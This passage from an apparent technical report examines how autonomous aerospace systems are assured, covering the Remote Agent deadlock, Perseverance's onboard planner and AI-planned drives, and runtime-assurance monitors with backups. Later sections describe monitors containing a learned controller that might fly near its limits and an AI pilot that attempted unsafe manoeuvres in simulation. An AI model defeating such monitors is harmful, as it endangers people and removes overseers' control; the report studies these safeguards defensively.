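These tests would expose a planner that fails whenever the battery is low and the wind is strong, but they could miss one that fails only if the nearest landing site is also closed. The share of combinations left untested grows quickly as a fault depends on more conditions. Any five variables have 32 combinations of values, and eight tests can include at most eight of them, so at least three-quarters go untested.

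Planners are also a poor fit for pairwise testing. Two nearly identical problems can lead to very different searches, so good coverage of the inputs doesn't guarantee good coverage of the search. The timing of events matters too, since a planner that can replan may respond differently when the wind rises before take-off than when it rises halfway to the destination.

### The Remote Agent deadlock

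Remote Agent ran on Deep Space 1, a NASA probe for testing new technology, between 17 and 21 May 1999, according to Benard, Dorais and colleagues in *Remote Agent Experiment*. It took goals from people on Earth and worked out how to achieve them. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) lists replanning on board after an unrecoverable failure among the abilities Remote Agent was meant to demonstrate. Its developers had intended it to control the spacecraft for the whole mission, but Freed and colleagues report that it got only partial control, for two weeks in which nothing critical was due to happen.

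Early in development, researchers had translated part of the executive by hand into the language of the model checker SPIN. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues report in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* that SPIN found five concurrency errors, in which tasks running at the same time interfere with one another. The developers acknowledged that testing would not have found these errors.

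Some of the errors came from missing *critical sections*. A critical section is a stretch of code that a task must finish without interference from others. For example, a task may check for new work, find none and prepare to sleep until another task wakes it. Without a critical section, the other task can send the wake-up signal between the check and the sleep. The signal then has no effect, and the first task sleeps forever. Testers rarely see this because the signal has to arrive in that brief interval.

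*Model Checking Programs* reports that developers later repeated one of these mistakes in a related module that the SPIN study hadn't covered. In flight, that module caused a *deadlock*, in which tasks wait for one another and none can continue. The mission team suspended the experiment. SpaceDaily (1999) reported that the probable cause was a small bug and that the team was considering a second session on 21 May to complete the remaining objectives.

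This is good evidence that model checking finds errors that testing misses and that matter in flight. But it only helped with code that someone had translated. Freed and colleagues cite a follow-up study that concluded that more automated tools would have made the method cheaper and very likely caught the error before launch. Validating every plan wouldn't have caught it, because the fault was in the executive.

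NASA researchers later ran a controlled experiment on the executive of the K9 rover. They compared model checking, static analysis (which examines code without running it) and runtime analysis (which looks for signs of errors while the code runs) with traditional testing. They seeded the executive with 12 bugs from the developers' records: five deadlocks, two cases of tasks interfering with shared data, and five faults in carrying out plans. They used one deadlock for training, leaving 11 bugs for the comparison. Freed and colleagues report that all three tools did better than testing in different ways, especially at finding concurrency errors.

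This is the kind of comparison that the human-machine team projects lacked, but it used only 11 faults. With one result per fault, a tool would have to find at least six faults that testing missed, and miss none that testing found, to reach significance in an exact paired test. The faults also came from one executive, and they can't show how the tools would perform on a domain model.

The results led to a new way of testing K9's executive. A model checker generated every possible plan structure up to a set size, and runtime analysis checked whether the executive carried each one out correctly. Unlike pairwise testing, this covers every structure within the size limit, but it can still miss faults that appear only in larger plans.

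### Perseverance's onboard planner

NASA's Perseverance rover has used an onboard planner since 5 October 2023. Operators at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) had previously sent a sequence that fixed the time of every activity and allowed generously for overruns. *In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines, 2024) cites a study of the earlier Curiosity rover in which activities took, on average, 28% less time than allotted. Operators now send up to 100 activities with priorities, time limits and dependencies. The planner schedules them greedily, and a controller starts each one earlier or later as conditions allow. If an activity fails or finishes well ahead of schedule, the planner makes a new schedule without consulting operators.

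JPL's engineers designed the planner partly to make it easier to assure. Reich and Chien (2025) explain in *Trusted Autonomy on Mars* that the planner never reconsiders an activity it has placed, which keeps its estimated running time below 30 seconds on a slow processor. The engineers replaced one calculation with a table lookup that always takes the same time. They then showed that the size of the input limits every part of the algorithm, which proves that the planner always stops. They also rejected a feature that would have adjusted how far ahead the planner committed to activities, because the gain didn't justify the extra software and testing.

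That proof doesn't show that the schedules are safe, so the engineers relied on tests for most of the remaining assurance. In flight, the planner has run between 5 and 55 times per Martian day, or *sol*, and about 16 times on average. If each of 16 runs could go only two ways, a single sol could unfold in 65,536 ways. JPL's main simulator takes about three hours to run one sol, so one copy would need more than a million years to run the 3.1 billion problems in the earlier example.

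The engineers therefore tested one capability at a time. In one test, activity C could run only if A had succeeded and B had finished. They made A fail, and the planner correctly dropped C from the schedule. Two later activities still ran because their dependencies allowed an earlier activity to be missing. If those dependencies had been stricter, one failure could have cancelled the rest of the sol's work.

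They also took plans the rover had already carried out on Mars and converted them to the new format. These plans replaced a formal campaign of randomly varied simulations, which Reich and Chien say would have been critical if the planner had been ready at landing. Real plans are good evidence about the work operators request, but weaker evidence about conditions the rover hasn't met or new kinds of plans operators might write once they have a flexible planner.

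By early 2025, JPL had run 182 test cases and recorded 65 problems, 59 of them (91%) in testing and six in flight. The true detection rate could be lower, because some faults may not have appeared yet. Many of the problems involved heating, since the planner has to warm motors and instruments before use and the time this takes depends on the temperature. Parjan and Gaines note that engineers resolved some problems by giving operators a new rule instead of changing the software. Part of the assurance then depends on people on Earth following the rule.

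*Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2026) reports that the planner had run the rover for more than 700 sols by December 2025. If the planner's chance of disabling the rover is the same every sol, 700 sols without this happening put that chance below about one in 230, with 95% confidence. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that NASA now wants the rover to operate for more than another decade, or about 3,500 sols. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an observer with no other evidence would give the planner only a 17% chance of running that long without disabling the rover. Most of the confidence in the planner therefore has to come from its design and tests. JPL has not published a comparison of how much confidence a different set of tests would have given.

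### Routes from a generative model

The onboard planner decides when the rover drives, but human planners normally choose the route. JPL used Claude, Anthropic's generative AI model, to plan the routes for drives on 8 and 10 December 2025. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) explains that the model analysed orbital images and slope data, identified features such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and produced a path marked by waypoints. The rover drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 metres on the second.

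Claude has no explicit list of actions and preconditions that an expert could inspect, and no proof shows that its routes are sound, so assurance had to come from checking each route. Before sending the commands, engineers ran them through a virtual replica of the rover and verified more than 500,000 telemetry variables. That number measures how much detail they checked in the simulated drives, not how many different situations they tried. According to JPL, the purpose was to make sure the commands were fully compatible with the rover's flight software, but a compatible command can still send the rover into soft sand.

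Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that the simulation predicted the rover's positions and any hazards along the route. Engineers then reviewed the routes and made minor changes. They divided the route more finely at a narrow corridor because ground-level images, which the model had not seen, gave them a clearer view of sand ripples on both sides. JPL's article says the route was made without input from human route planners and doesn't mention the changes. Both accounts can be true if people corrected the original route but didn't draw it.

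The correction shows why a reviewer needs information that the planner didn't have. If a simulation uses the same orbital images as the model, it can repeat the model's mistakes about the ground, just as VAL repeats mistakes in a domain model.

The rover also made some decisions itself. JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance's AI-Planned Drive on Mars* describes how engineers reconstruct why it chose one path over others during the second drive. In its standard autonomous mode, the rover steers around obstacles it detects and avoids zones that human planners have marked off limits. Maimone and colleagues report that the rover had driven about 32 of its 42 kilometres in this mode by December 2025.

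The drives therefore tested the model together with the simulation, the engineers and the rover's own navigation. Two successes are little evidence that even this combination is reliable. If half of all such drives failed, two drives would still have a one in four chance of both succeeding. Two successes show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 78%. Anthropic reports that JPL's engineers expect the model to halve the time spent planning routes, but saving time would not show that the model's routes are safer than those people draw.

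### Contingency landings

A contingency landing planner chooses where and how to land when an aircraft can't complete its flight. Garmin's Autoland, for example, can choose an airport and land some light aircraft if the pilot is incapacitated. Planning for an aircraft leaves less room for error than planning for a rover, which can usually stop and wait for instructions. A greedy planner might waste some of a rover's time on Mars by dropping a photograph, but it could kill everyone on board an aircraft by overlooking the only reachable runway.

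In this invented example, a light aircraft loses engine power 6,000 feet above the ground. If it glides nine feet forward for every foot it descends, it can travel about 8.9 nautical miles in still air. If it glides at 70 knots into a 20-knot headwind, it covers ground at only 50 knots, and its range falls to about 6.3 nautical miles. A planner that ignored the wind might choose a runway eight nautical miles away. A validator with the same domain model would accept the plan, and the aircraft would land well short of the runway.

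The time spent planning also matters. This aircraft descends at nearly 800 feet per minute, so if it circled for 30 seconds while the planner searched, it would lose about 400 feet of height and more than half a mile of range in still air. An evaluator should measure the planner's longest planning time as well as its average, and count a correct answer that comes too late as a failure.

When no safe landing site exists, a validator that requires every safety condition to hold would reject every plan, although landing in an empty field is clearly better than landing on a crowded road. The evaluator instead has to judge whether the planner chose the least dangerous option, which means ranking the possible outcomes in advance.

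Model checking can help with the software around such a planner. *Formal Verification of an Autonomy Architecture for Unmanned Aircraft* (2024) describes SPIN models of important modules in ICAROUS, NASA's software for autonomous drones. SPIN can show whether those models could deadlock or violate a stated rule, as it did for Remote Agent. It can't show whether a field that looks empty on a map is actually empty. Determining that would depend on sensors and learned perception.

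### Fixed plans, approved plans and replanning

As planners gain autonomy, the main work of assurance moves from the plan to the software that produces it:

| | Fixed plan | Plan approved by a person | Replanning without approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Example on Perseverance** | Timed sequences used before October 2023 | Routes for December 2025 | Schedules since October 2023 |
| **Main evidence** | Simulation and review of each plan | The same, plus evidence that the reviewer can spot a bad plan | Proofs and tests of the engine, domain model and executive |
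| **If conditions change** | The spacecraft may have to stop and wait | Someone has to approve a new plan | The planner makes a new plan |

Fixed plans are the easiest to check, but only if people can predict the conditions in which the spacecraft will carry them out. Amini, Azari and colleagues (2020) argue in *Advancing the Scientific Frontier with Increasingly Autonomous Systems* that plans made in advance can't assure safe control if conditions change faster than people can respond. In 2005, NASA's Deep Impact probe had to hit a comet seven kilometres wide at ten kilometres per second. A fixed plan would have been easier to verify, but it would have been more likely to miss because nobody on Earth could determine the comet's exact size, shape and orbit beforehand. The probe therefore had to navigate by itself.

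As in human-machine teams, a person's approval of a plan adds protection only if they have the time and information to find a mistake. *Large Language Model Explainability for Planning Lunar Rover Trajectories under Uncertainty* (2026) proposes using language models to explain a lunar rover's routes to people who don't know how the planner works. The explanations might help them ask better questions, but a clear explanation could also make a bad route more persuasive. An evaluator could test this by giving reviewers sound and faulty routes, with and without explanations, and counting how many of each they approve.

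Approval also takes time. A signal takes about 20 minutes to reach Mars, so a request and its reply would take at least 40 minutes. If Perseverance had to ask permission for all 16 of its schedules on an average sol, it would spend more than ten hours waiting. Instead, operators approve the activities and constraints and leave the schedule to the planner. Afterwards, JPL's engineers can rerun the scheduling code from the conditions recorded in flight to see how the planner reached a decision. This helps them correct later plans, but it comes too late to prevent the rover from carrying out a bad schedule.

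Plan validation could still be useful during replanning if the validator ran on board, since checking a plan takes much less computing than finding one. But the spacecraft would also need a safe fallback for when the validator rejected a plan, which would make this a form of runtime assurance.

To test whether a method remains useful as autonomy increases, an evaluator could plant the same fault in all three arrangements. For example, the domain model might not require the arm to be stowed before the rover drives. The fault may be harmless in the morning's schedule because another activity happens to stow the arm first. But if that activity failed at noon, the planner could produce a new schedule in which the rover drives with its arm extended, and nobody would see that schedule until after the drive. A person or method that checks only the morning's schedule would miss the fault, while model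 checking the domain model could find it before the rover left Earth.

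## Testing an approach on runtime assurance

An onboard plan validator with a safe fallback would be one form of runtime assurance. In most forms, engineers keep the monitor and the backup simple enough to verify by conventional methods, even if they can't verify the function that normally flies the aircraft. The safety argument then depends on the monitor, the backup, and the switch to the backup, so an evaluator has to test all three.

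### The Simplex arrangement

Most designs are versions of the *Simplex architecture*. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace it to a 1998 proposal by Seto and colleagues. Sha applied it to aerospace in 2001, as a way of using "simplicity to control complexity". A drone flying toward the edge of its approved airspace illustrates the parts:

- The *complex function* chooses the drone's commands in normal flight. It may be a neural network, a planner or a human pilot.
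- The *monitor* checks whether the drone can still stop before the edge.
- The *switching logic* determines whose commands reach the motors.
- The *backup* is a simple controller that brakes and then hovers.

Normally the complex function's commands reach the motors unchanged. If the next command would leave too little room to stop, the switching logic sends the backup's commands instead. If the logic returns control as soon as the danger passes, and the complex function is still steering toward the same waypoint, the drone will accelerate toward the edge again. Control can then switch back and forth, which engineers call *chattering*. A *latched* design prevents this by keeping the backup in control until a separate condition is met, such as a pilot giving approval.

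*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) explains that this arrangement appeals to developers of autonomous systems because the monitor doesn't depend on how the complex function works. Verifying the monitor therefore gets no harder as the function becomes more complex, and engineers don't have to repeat the work when they update the function. If this is true in practice, runtime assurance should lose less of its benefit as autonomy increases than methods that analyse the complex function itself.

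### When to switch

A drone can be inside its airspace and still be certain to leave it, because it is flying too fast to stop. The mathematics therefore uses two sets of states. Let x be the drone's state, meaning its position and speed. The *constraint set* contains every state that obeys the limit now. The *safe set*, S, is a part of the constraint set that the drone never leaves while the backup is in control:

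if x(t₀) ∈ S, then x(t) ∈ S for all t ≥ t₀

Suppose the drone is d metres from the edge and approaching it at speed v, and can brake at up to a metres per second squared. It obeys the limit as long as d ≥ 0. But it needs v²/(2a) metres to stop, so it is in the safe set only if

h = d − v²/(2a) ≥ 0

In an invented example, the drone is flying at 10 metres per second and can brake at 2 metres per second squared, so it needs 25 metres to stop. At 30 metres from the edge, h is 5 and the drone is safe. At 20 metres, h is −5 and nothing can prevent the drone from crossing the edge.

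The monitor has to act before the drone leaves the safe set. At each step, it predicts the next state, x′, that the requested command would produce. The switching condition is:

- if x′ ∈ S, use the requested command
- otherwise, use the backup's command

Suppose the monitor runs ten times a second, the drone is 27 metres from the edge, and the complex function requests full acceleration of 2 metres per second squared. A tenth of a second later, the drone would be 25.99 metres from the edge and would need 26.01 metres to stop. The monitor therefore rejects the command and switches to the backup, which brakes the drone. The monitor would have accepted a request to hold the same speed, because the drone would then be 26 metres from the edge and need only 25 metres to stop.

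Braking in a straight line gives a simple formula for the safe set, but engineers may not be able to find one for a more complicated aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues describe an alternative in which the monitor simulates the backup manoeuvre during flight and checks that it ends in a safe state, such as a hover for a drone or a holding circle for an aeroplane. This works for more kinds of aircraft and adapts more easily to changed conditions, but its predictions are less accurate for longer manoeuvres.

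### Correcting commands gradually

A Simplex switch lets the drone accelerate until almost the last moment and then brakes as hard as it can. A *control barrier function* allows a gentler response. It is a function such as h that is zero at the edge of the safe set and positive inside, and for which a permitted command always exists that satisfies

dh/dt + k·h ≥ 0

Here k is a positive number that the designer chooses. The condition lets h fall quickly when it is large but not at all when it reaches zero, so the drone can approach the edge of the safe set but can't cross it. If u is the drone's acceleration toward the airspace edge, then dh/dt = −v(1 + u/a), and the condition becomes

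u ≤ a(k·h/v − 1)

At each step, a filter picks the command that satisfies this condition and is closest to the requested one. The table uses the same drone, flying at 10 metres per second, with k set to 1 per second. In every row, the complex function requests full acceleration.

| Distance from the edge | h | Command from the filter | Command from the Simplex switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 m | 20 m | Full acceleration | Full acceleration |
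| 35 m | 10 m | Hold speed | Full acceleration |
| 30 m | 5 m | Half braking | Full acceleration |
| 25 m | 0 m | Full braking | Full braking |

The filter avoids chattering but intervenes earlier and needs more computation. A smaller k would make it intervene even earlier. Hobbs and colleagues cite the Robotarium, a laboratory where members of the public can run their own code on a group of robots. Checking everyone's code in advance would be too much work, so such a filter prevents collisions whatever the code does. The filter's safe set is fairly easy to calculate because the robots move simply.

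Both methods depend on an accurate model of the vehicle. If a tailwind reduced the drone's braking to 1.6 metres per second squared, it would need 31 metres to stop instead of 25. If it began braking 25 metres from the boundary, as the monitor's rule requires, it would stop about six metres outside its airspace. Engineers can require the condition to hold for every wind up to a stated strength, but this makes the safe set smaller. An evaluator should therefore test the vehicle in conditions near and beyond those the model allows for, because a simulator that uses the monitor's own model will never reveal this error.

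### What NASA's researchers and ASTM ask for

The NASA researchers who proposed assurance efficacy also set conditions for using runtime assurance. For Neogi and colleagues, the method is useful only if:

- engineers can state clearly which safety properties to monitor
- the monitors are independent of the system they observe and interfere with it as little as possible
- engineers can demonstrate that the monitors check those properties correctly
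- conventional methods can assure the monitors and the architecture to the required development assurance level
- the monitors have a higher assurance level than the system they observe

These conditions cover detection. The method also needs an action that always keeps the vehicle safe or returns it to safety, and that action needs the same assurance that the monitored function would have needed.

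Hobbs and colleagues describe a design that doesn't require engineers to prove that the backup always works. Before accepting a command, the system simulates the backup's path and stores the latest one that ends safely. If the backup later fails to find a new path, the vehicle follows the stored one. Engineers still have to verify the simulation and the check that a path ends safely.

The main standard is ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), or F3269-21. It replaced a 2017 edition, and ASTM's document history showed no later edition as of mid-2026. ASTM wrote the standard for drones of every size, but parts may also suit crewed aircraft. A developer derives requirements from the standard, adds them to the specification of the larger system, then verifies and validates them.

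F3269-21 divides the protection into an input manager, a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions, its term for backups. The input manager checks data from less trusted sources before the other parts use it. Nagarajan and colleagues, who describe the draft on which ASTM's members voted, write that these parts need the assurance level that the complex function's job requires. If a failure of that function could be catastrophic, the parts need level A. This is compatible with NASA's demand that the protection have a higher level than the system it monitors, because engineers use runtime assurance when they can't develop the complex function to the level its job requires.

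The draft also has a test for *coverage*. At every point where the complex function may operate, the aircraft needs a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a backup that can keep it safe. For example, if a monitor relies on a camera that works only in daylight, the developer must add another monitor or forbid night flights. An evaluator can use this rule to look for gaps before running any tests.

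When a system has several monitors, the switch must receive one unambiguous instruction, so designers have to decide which monitor takes priority. ASTM F3269-21 leaves this choice to them. It also excludes the integration of hardware and software, so complying with the standard doesn't show that the finished installation works.

### How much protection the parts give together

A calculation with assumed values shows how much depends on the parts failing independently. Suppose the complex function would leave its limits once in a thousand hours, and that the monitor and the backup each fail on one demand in a thousand. If r is the rate of demands, m and b are the chances that the monitor and the backup fail, and c is the share of demands on which a common cause defeats the protection, the vehicle leaves its limits at a rate of

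r × [c + (1 − c)(m + b − mb)]

If all failures are independent, c is zero and the rate is about 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, 500 times lower than without protection. If a common cause defeats the protection on 1% of demands, the rate is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, six times higher. By the limits for transport aircraft, the lower rate would be acceptable for a major failure but not for a hazardous one, and the higher rate is slightly too high even for a major failure.

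Making the parts more reliable would hardly lower the common-cause rate. A monitor ten times as reliable would cut the independent rate almost in half, to 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, but would reduce the common-cause rate only from 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Cutting the common cause from 1% of demands to 0.1% would reduce the common-cause rate to about 3 × 10⁻⁶. A faulty GPS receiver could be such a cause if the complex function and the monitor both use it, because the same error that sends the drone over the edge would also keep the monitor from detecting the crossing.

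As with pilots' late responses, an evaluator would need about 3,000 failure-free demands to show that the monitor fails less than once in a thousand. At one demand per thousand hours, that would take three million flight hours, so testers have to create the demands. They can do this quickly in a simulator, but if the simulator always gives the monitor perfect sensor data, they would miss the GPS fault however many tests they ran.

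### False switches and bad switches

The calculation leaves out the danger of switching when nothing is wrong. Suppose the monitor switches needlessly once in a hundred hours, and the backup puts the vehicle in danger on one use in a thousand. This adds a risk of 10⁻⁵ per hour, five times the independent rate above. The monitor is still worthwhile for a complex function that leaves its limits once in a thousand hours. But if better engineering reduced that to once in a million hours, the vehicle would be about ten times safer without the monitor. Hobbs and colleagues advise against runtime assurance where a simple controller could do the whole job, partly because it adds components that can fail.

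The acceptable number of false alarms depends on their consequences. A lift door that reopens for no reason is a minor nuisance, so lift designers can accept many false alarms to avoid closing the door on someone. Pilots are less tolerant of an aircraft that takes over without cause. In a study of the US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), one pilot expected that a single false manoeuvre would probably make pilots turn the system off.

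A switch can also make a real emergency worse. Auto GCAS normally rolls the aircraft level and pulls up. Hobbs and colleagues explain that if a navigation sensor failed, it could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The designers therefore added checks on the hardware and software behind each manoeuvre. They also blocked the manoeuvre during landing and aerial refuelling, and at very low speeds. They ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot.

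Runtime assurance is harder when an aircraft faces two dangers at once. For example, an aircraft about to hit the ground may also be about to leave its permitted airspace. One NASA design handles the most critical danger first, as a pilot would, which could mean climbing across the boundary. A single system that considers both dangers might find a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it costs more and takes longer to develop. Evaluators should therefore test combinations of dangers, because two monitors that work perfectly alone may lead to the wrong action together.

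### NASA's drone tests

Neogi and colleagues describe a small NASA drone that must choose among several responses in flight. *Safeguard* warns when the drone is about to break a constraint such as a no-fly zone. A second function estimates the risk from the battery, engine, wind and nearby people, and recommends a response. A third function, *Contingency Select and Trigger*, combines this information and sends a command to the autopilot.

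An early warning from Safeguard makes the drone hold its position while the operator decides what to do. An urgent alert makes it land immediately. If Safeguard has issued no urgent alert but the estimated risk is high, the drone may hover, land where it is, return to its launch point or fly to the nearest landing site. The selector finds its response in a table that engineers load before the flight, and uses that response even if the risk function recommended a different one. It also checks that the autopilot can currently carry out the command. The operator can override the response if the radio link is working.

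The team identified more than 90,000 possible software test cases, of which 472 were relevant failure cases. Removing duplicates left 92. The team ran all 92 with flight logs and a simulation tool and compared the results with what they expected. They then corrected the design errors they found and reran every case. Someone independent then verified the results.

This is a sensible way to test logic that uses a fixed table, because the same inputs should always give the same response. But a pass shows only that the software chose the response its designers expected, which may not have been the safest one. The 92 cases aren't a random sample of flights, so they can't be used to estimate a failure rate. Neogi and colleagues don't report how many errors the tests found and mention no seeded faults, so the number of errors remaining is unknown.

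These tests can't settle two questions about the design. Safeguard's warnings take priority because engineers developed Safeguard to a higher standard than the other functions, but leaving the airspace isn't always the worst danger. If the battery is failing, holding position to wait for the operator could be worse than continuing to a landing site. The drone also depends on a commercial autopilot to carry out every response, and the autopilot was the only onboard software the team didn't develop to NASA's standards. If it fails, both normal flight and the backup may fail with it, which is the kind of common-cause failure that dominated the calculation above. Checking which modes are available helps only if the autopilot reports them correctly.

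Flight tests began in the autumn of 2021 and covered four uses of the drone along with various abnormal situations. Neogi and colleagues give no flight measurements and leave the preliminary results to two companion papers. Timely warnings and correct mode changes would show that the parts work, but showing their assurance efficacy requires a comparison with unprotected flights.

### The record in fighter aircraft

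Auto GCAS has the strongest operational record of any system described here. The human pilot is the complex function. The system compares the aircraft's predicted recovery path with a digital terrain map and takes control if the path is about to intersect the terrain.

To decide how late an automatic recovery should start, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive toward the ground at various angles and speeds and pull up when they felt they had to. The pilots then rated the timing of each recovery and their own anxiety. The researchers concluded that an automatic manoeuvre wouldn't be a nuisance if it started less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up by then.

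The Air Force began installing Auto GCAS on F-16s with digital flight controls in autumn 2014. In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn of nearly 9g, and his aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in under ten seconds. His instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. Auto GCAS then levelled the wings and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Hobbs and Li, who both worked at sites of the Air Force Research Laboratory, credit the system with saving 13 pilots in 12 F-16s (*Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, 2023).

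This is good evidence that runtime assurance can save lives. An unconscious pilot in a steep dive has little chance of recovering in time, so it is fairly clear that the aircraft would have crashed without the system. The count is weaker evidence of reliability because it leaves out collisions the system failed to prevent and unnecessary manoeuvres. Even if the system had never failed, 12 successes would show with 95% confidence only that it fails on fewer than about 22% of demands. Hobbs and colleagues mention a reliability of 98%, but they don't define what counts as a failure.

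The record also comes from human pilots, who rarely fly at the ground on purpose. A learned controller might constantly fly close to the limits if that helped it complete its task, so it could place far more demands on the monitor, and different kinds of demands. This is a reason to test the protection with a complex function built to defeat it. If the mathematical guarantee is sound, the protection should hold even against such a function.

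The US Air Force Test Pilot School and 3Laws Robotics have started to do this with Guardrails, a runtime assurance system on the X-62 VISTA test aircraft. Aerospace America reports that human pilots tried to exceed the system's limits on area, altitude and g-forces, and couldn't. In July 2025, the two organisations launched a programme to extend Guardrails to AI pilots. The first phase tested it with an AI pilot only in simulation, where Guardrails kept the aircraft safe even when the AI attempted unsafe manoeuvres. The report doesn't give the number of attempts. Human testers are also limited by their reaction times and imagination. Adaptive stress testing, which NASA has used to search for likely failures, could look for sequences of commands that a person might not try.

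### Turning written requirements into monitors

A monitor can only check a requirement that is precise enough for a computer. NASA has developed tools that do much of the translation. Engineers write requirements in FRET, the Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool, using a restricted form of English. Each sentence states when the requirement applies, what triggers it, which component must respond, how quickly, and what the response must be. For example:

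"In flight, when the battery charge falls below 30%, the drone shall, within five seconds, start returning."

FRET turns the sentence into a formula in temporal logic, which describes how events must follow one another in time. Another tool, Ogma, turns the formula into a monitor in the Copilot language. Copilot produces C code that uses a fixed amount of memory, so the code can run on a small flight computer. For a drone that measures its battery ten times a second, the monitor starts counting readings when the charge first falls below 30% and raises an alarm if 50 readings pass before the drone starts returning.

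Writing requirements this way exposes questions that are easy to miss in ordinary English. For example, a battery's apparent charge may dip during a climb and recover two seconds later. The engineers have to decide whether the drone should still return, and they can check their intention against the exact meaning FRET gives the requirement. The tools can't detect that 30% is too low for a worn battery, or that the engineers forgot a requirement about wind.

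Translation can introduce errors too. In the study of the machine copilot, a wrongly declared variable made false properties pass, and a similar mistake could produce a monitor that never raises an alarm. An evaluator can check for this by feeding the monitor recorded flights with known violations and counting how many it detects.

The battery monitor reports that the drone has failed to return, but it doesn't bring the drone back, and even a perfect alarm may come too late. Neogi and colleagues point out that checking a requirement during flight doesn't solve the problem of designing a safe response. For a safe response, the monitor needs an earlier threshold that leaves enough charge to complete the backup manoeuvre.

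### Monitoring at higher levels of automation

As machines take over more of a pilot's work, monitors have to check more than the aircraft's immediate movements. Hobbs and colleagues describe a nested design with a monitor for each layer of decisions. The innermost monitor keeps the aircraft stable. The next checks the commands that steer it between waypoints, another checks that the waypoints themselves are safe, and the outermost checks how the mission planner assigns tasks. The table applies this idea to a delivery drone at the three levels of automation used earlier:

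| Level | What a monitor can check | Available backup |
|---|---|---|
| Advised | Stability, speed, height and airspace limits, and whether a recommended landing site is within range | The pilot or an automatic manoeuvre |
| Supervised | The same limits, plus each route the machine chooses and whether the pilot's radio link works | An automatic manoeuvre, with the pilot as a further backup |
| Fully automatic | The same limits, plus whether the drone always has enough charge to reach a safe landing site | An automatic manoeuvre only |

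Limits on movement can stay the same at all three levels, so tests of the monitors that enforce them are the most likely to carry over from one level to the next. The backup changes more between levels. In an example that an FAA specialist contributed to F3269-21, a learning autopilot has an automatic backup, and the pilot can take over if both fail. A fully automatic drone lacks that last protection. A German cargo drone project chose a drastic alternative, in which the system ends the flight if the drone crosses its boundary, before the drone can reach people. This is acceptable only because the drone carries nobody and flies over unpopulated areas.

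A geographic limit is relatively easy to monitor. The drone's position and speed show how much room it has left, and stopping usually keeps it within the limit. A goal such as "the drone eventually delivers the medicine to the clinic" can't be monitored in the same way, because however long the drone has been flying, it might still arrive. A 30-minute deadline makes the goal checkable, but the monitor can't confirm a failure until the 30 minutes are up.

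To be useful, the monitor has to predict whether the drone will arrive in time. If the drone has six kilometres left to fly and ten minutes to do it in, it should arrive with 100 seconds to spare at a ground speed of 12 metres per second. If a headwind cuts its speed to 8 metres per second for the whole distance, it will be two and a half minutes late. The prediction therefore depends on weather the drone hasn't reached yet, whereas the distance to a boundary depends only on where the drone is now.

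It is also less obvious what the backup should do. Hovering would keep the drone inside its airspace but guarantee a late delivery. Flying faster might save the patient but use the charge needed for a safe landing. A monitor can enforce a minimum charge without any information about the patient, but it can't determine whether the medicine justifies a greater risk unless someone has already decided that and written the decision into a requirement.

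## Comparing results across the three cases

No published study seems to have tested one assurance approach on human-machine teams, automated planners and runtime assurance at several levels of automation. *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella, 2023) reviewed techniques for vehicles that use machine learning and found no framework for comparing how thorough or effective they are. An evaluator therefore has to assemble the comparison from separate studies, which used different systems, faults, analysts and measures.

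Most of the studies of the three cases had no baseline, which makes their results hard to compare. Suppose one study reports that a method found 80% of the faults in a machine that gives advice, and another reports that it found 60% in a machine that acts alone. Either more autonomy or harder faults could explain the drop. If a baseline method found 50% in the first study and 30% in the second, the gain would be 30 percentage points in both. Without the baselines, readers could not tell that the gain was the same.

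### The evidence for each case and level

The table groups the approaches into formal verification, hazard analysis, and testing, which includes operational use. For runtime assurance, the table gives the level of the monitored function. "Proof" includes model checking, and "flight data" includes data from real vehicles driving or taxiing. "Nothing" means only that none of these studies reports a result.

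| Case and level | Formal verification | Hazard analysis | Testing and operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Team:** machine advises | Proof (AHMIIAS copilot) | Nothing | Simulation (AHMIIAS copilot) |
| **Team:** person supervises | Nothing | Expert judgement (crewed and uncrewed aircraft) | Simulation (drone deliveries) |
| **Team:** machine acts alone | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| **Planner:** person approves the plan | Nothing | Nothing | Simulation and flight data (AI-planned rover routes) |
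| **Planner:** person supervises | Proof for part of the software (Remote Agent) | Nothing | Flight data (Remote Agent) |
| **Planner:** machine acts alone | Proof that the search ends (Perseverance) | Expert judgement (small satellite) | Simulation and flight data (Perseverance) |
| **Runtime assurance:** function advises | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| **Runtime assurance:** person supervises | Nothing | Nothing | Simulation and flight data (NASA drone) |
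| **Runtime assurance:** function acts alone | Proof (taxiing aircraft) | Expert judgement (neural network controller) | Simulation and flight data (taxiing aircraft) |

Fourteen of the table's 27 cells have entries, but entries in the same column rarely measure the same thing. One proof shows that a copilot respects the pilot's answer, and another shows that a scheduler always stops searching. Neither proof shows whether formal verification becomes more or less useful as autonomy increases. The flight data also vary in strength. For the NASA drone, Ancel (2024) reports a second set of flights in which onboard functions commanded manoeuvres in response to hazards, which is evidence that the functions work together in the air. The Air Force's collision avoidance system has a much longer record, but it isn't in the table because it monitors a human pilot.

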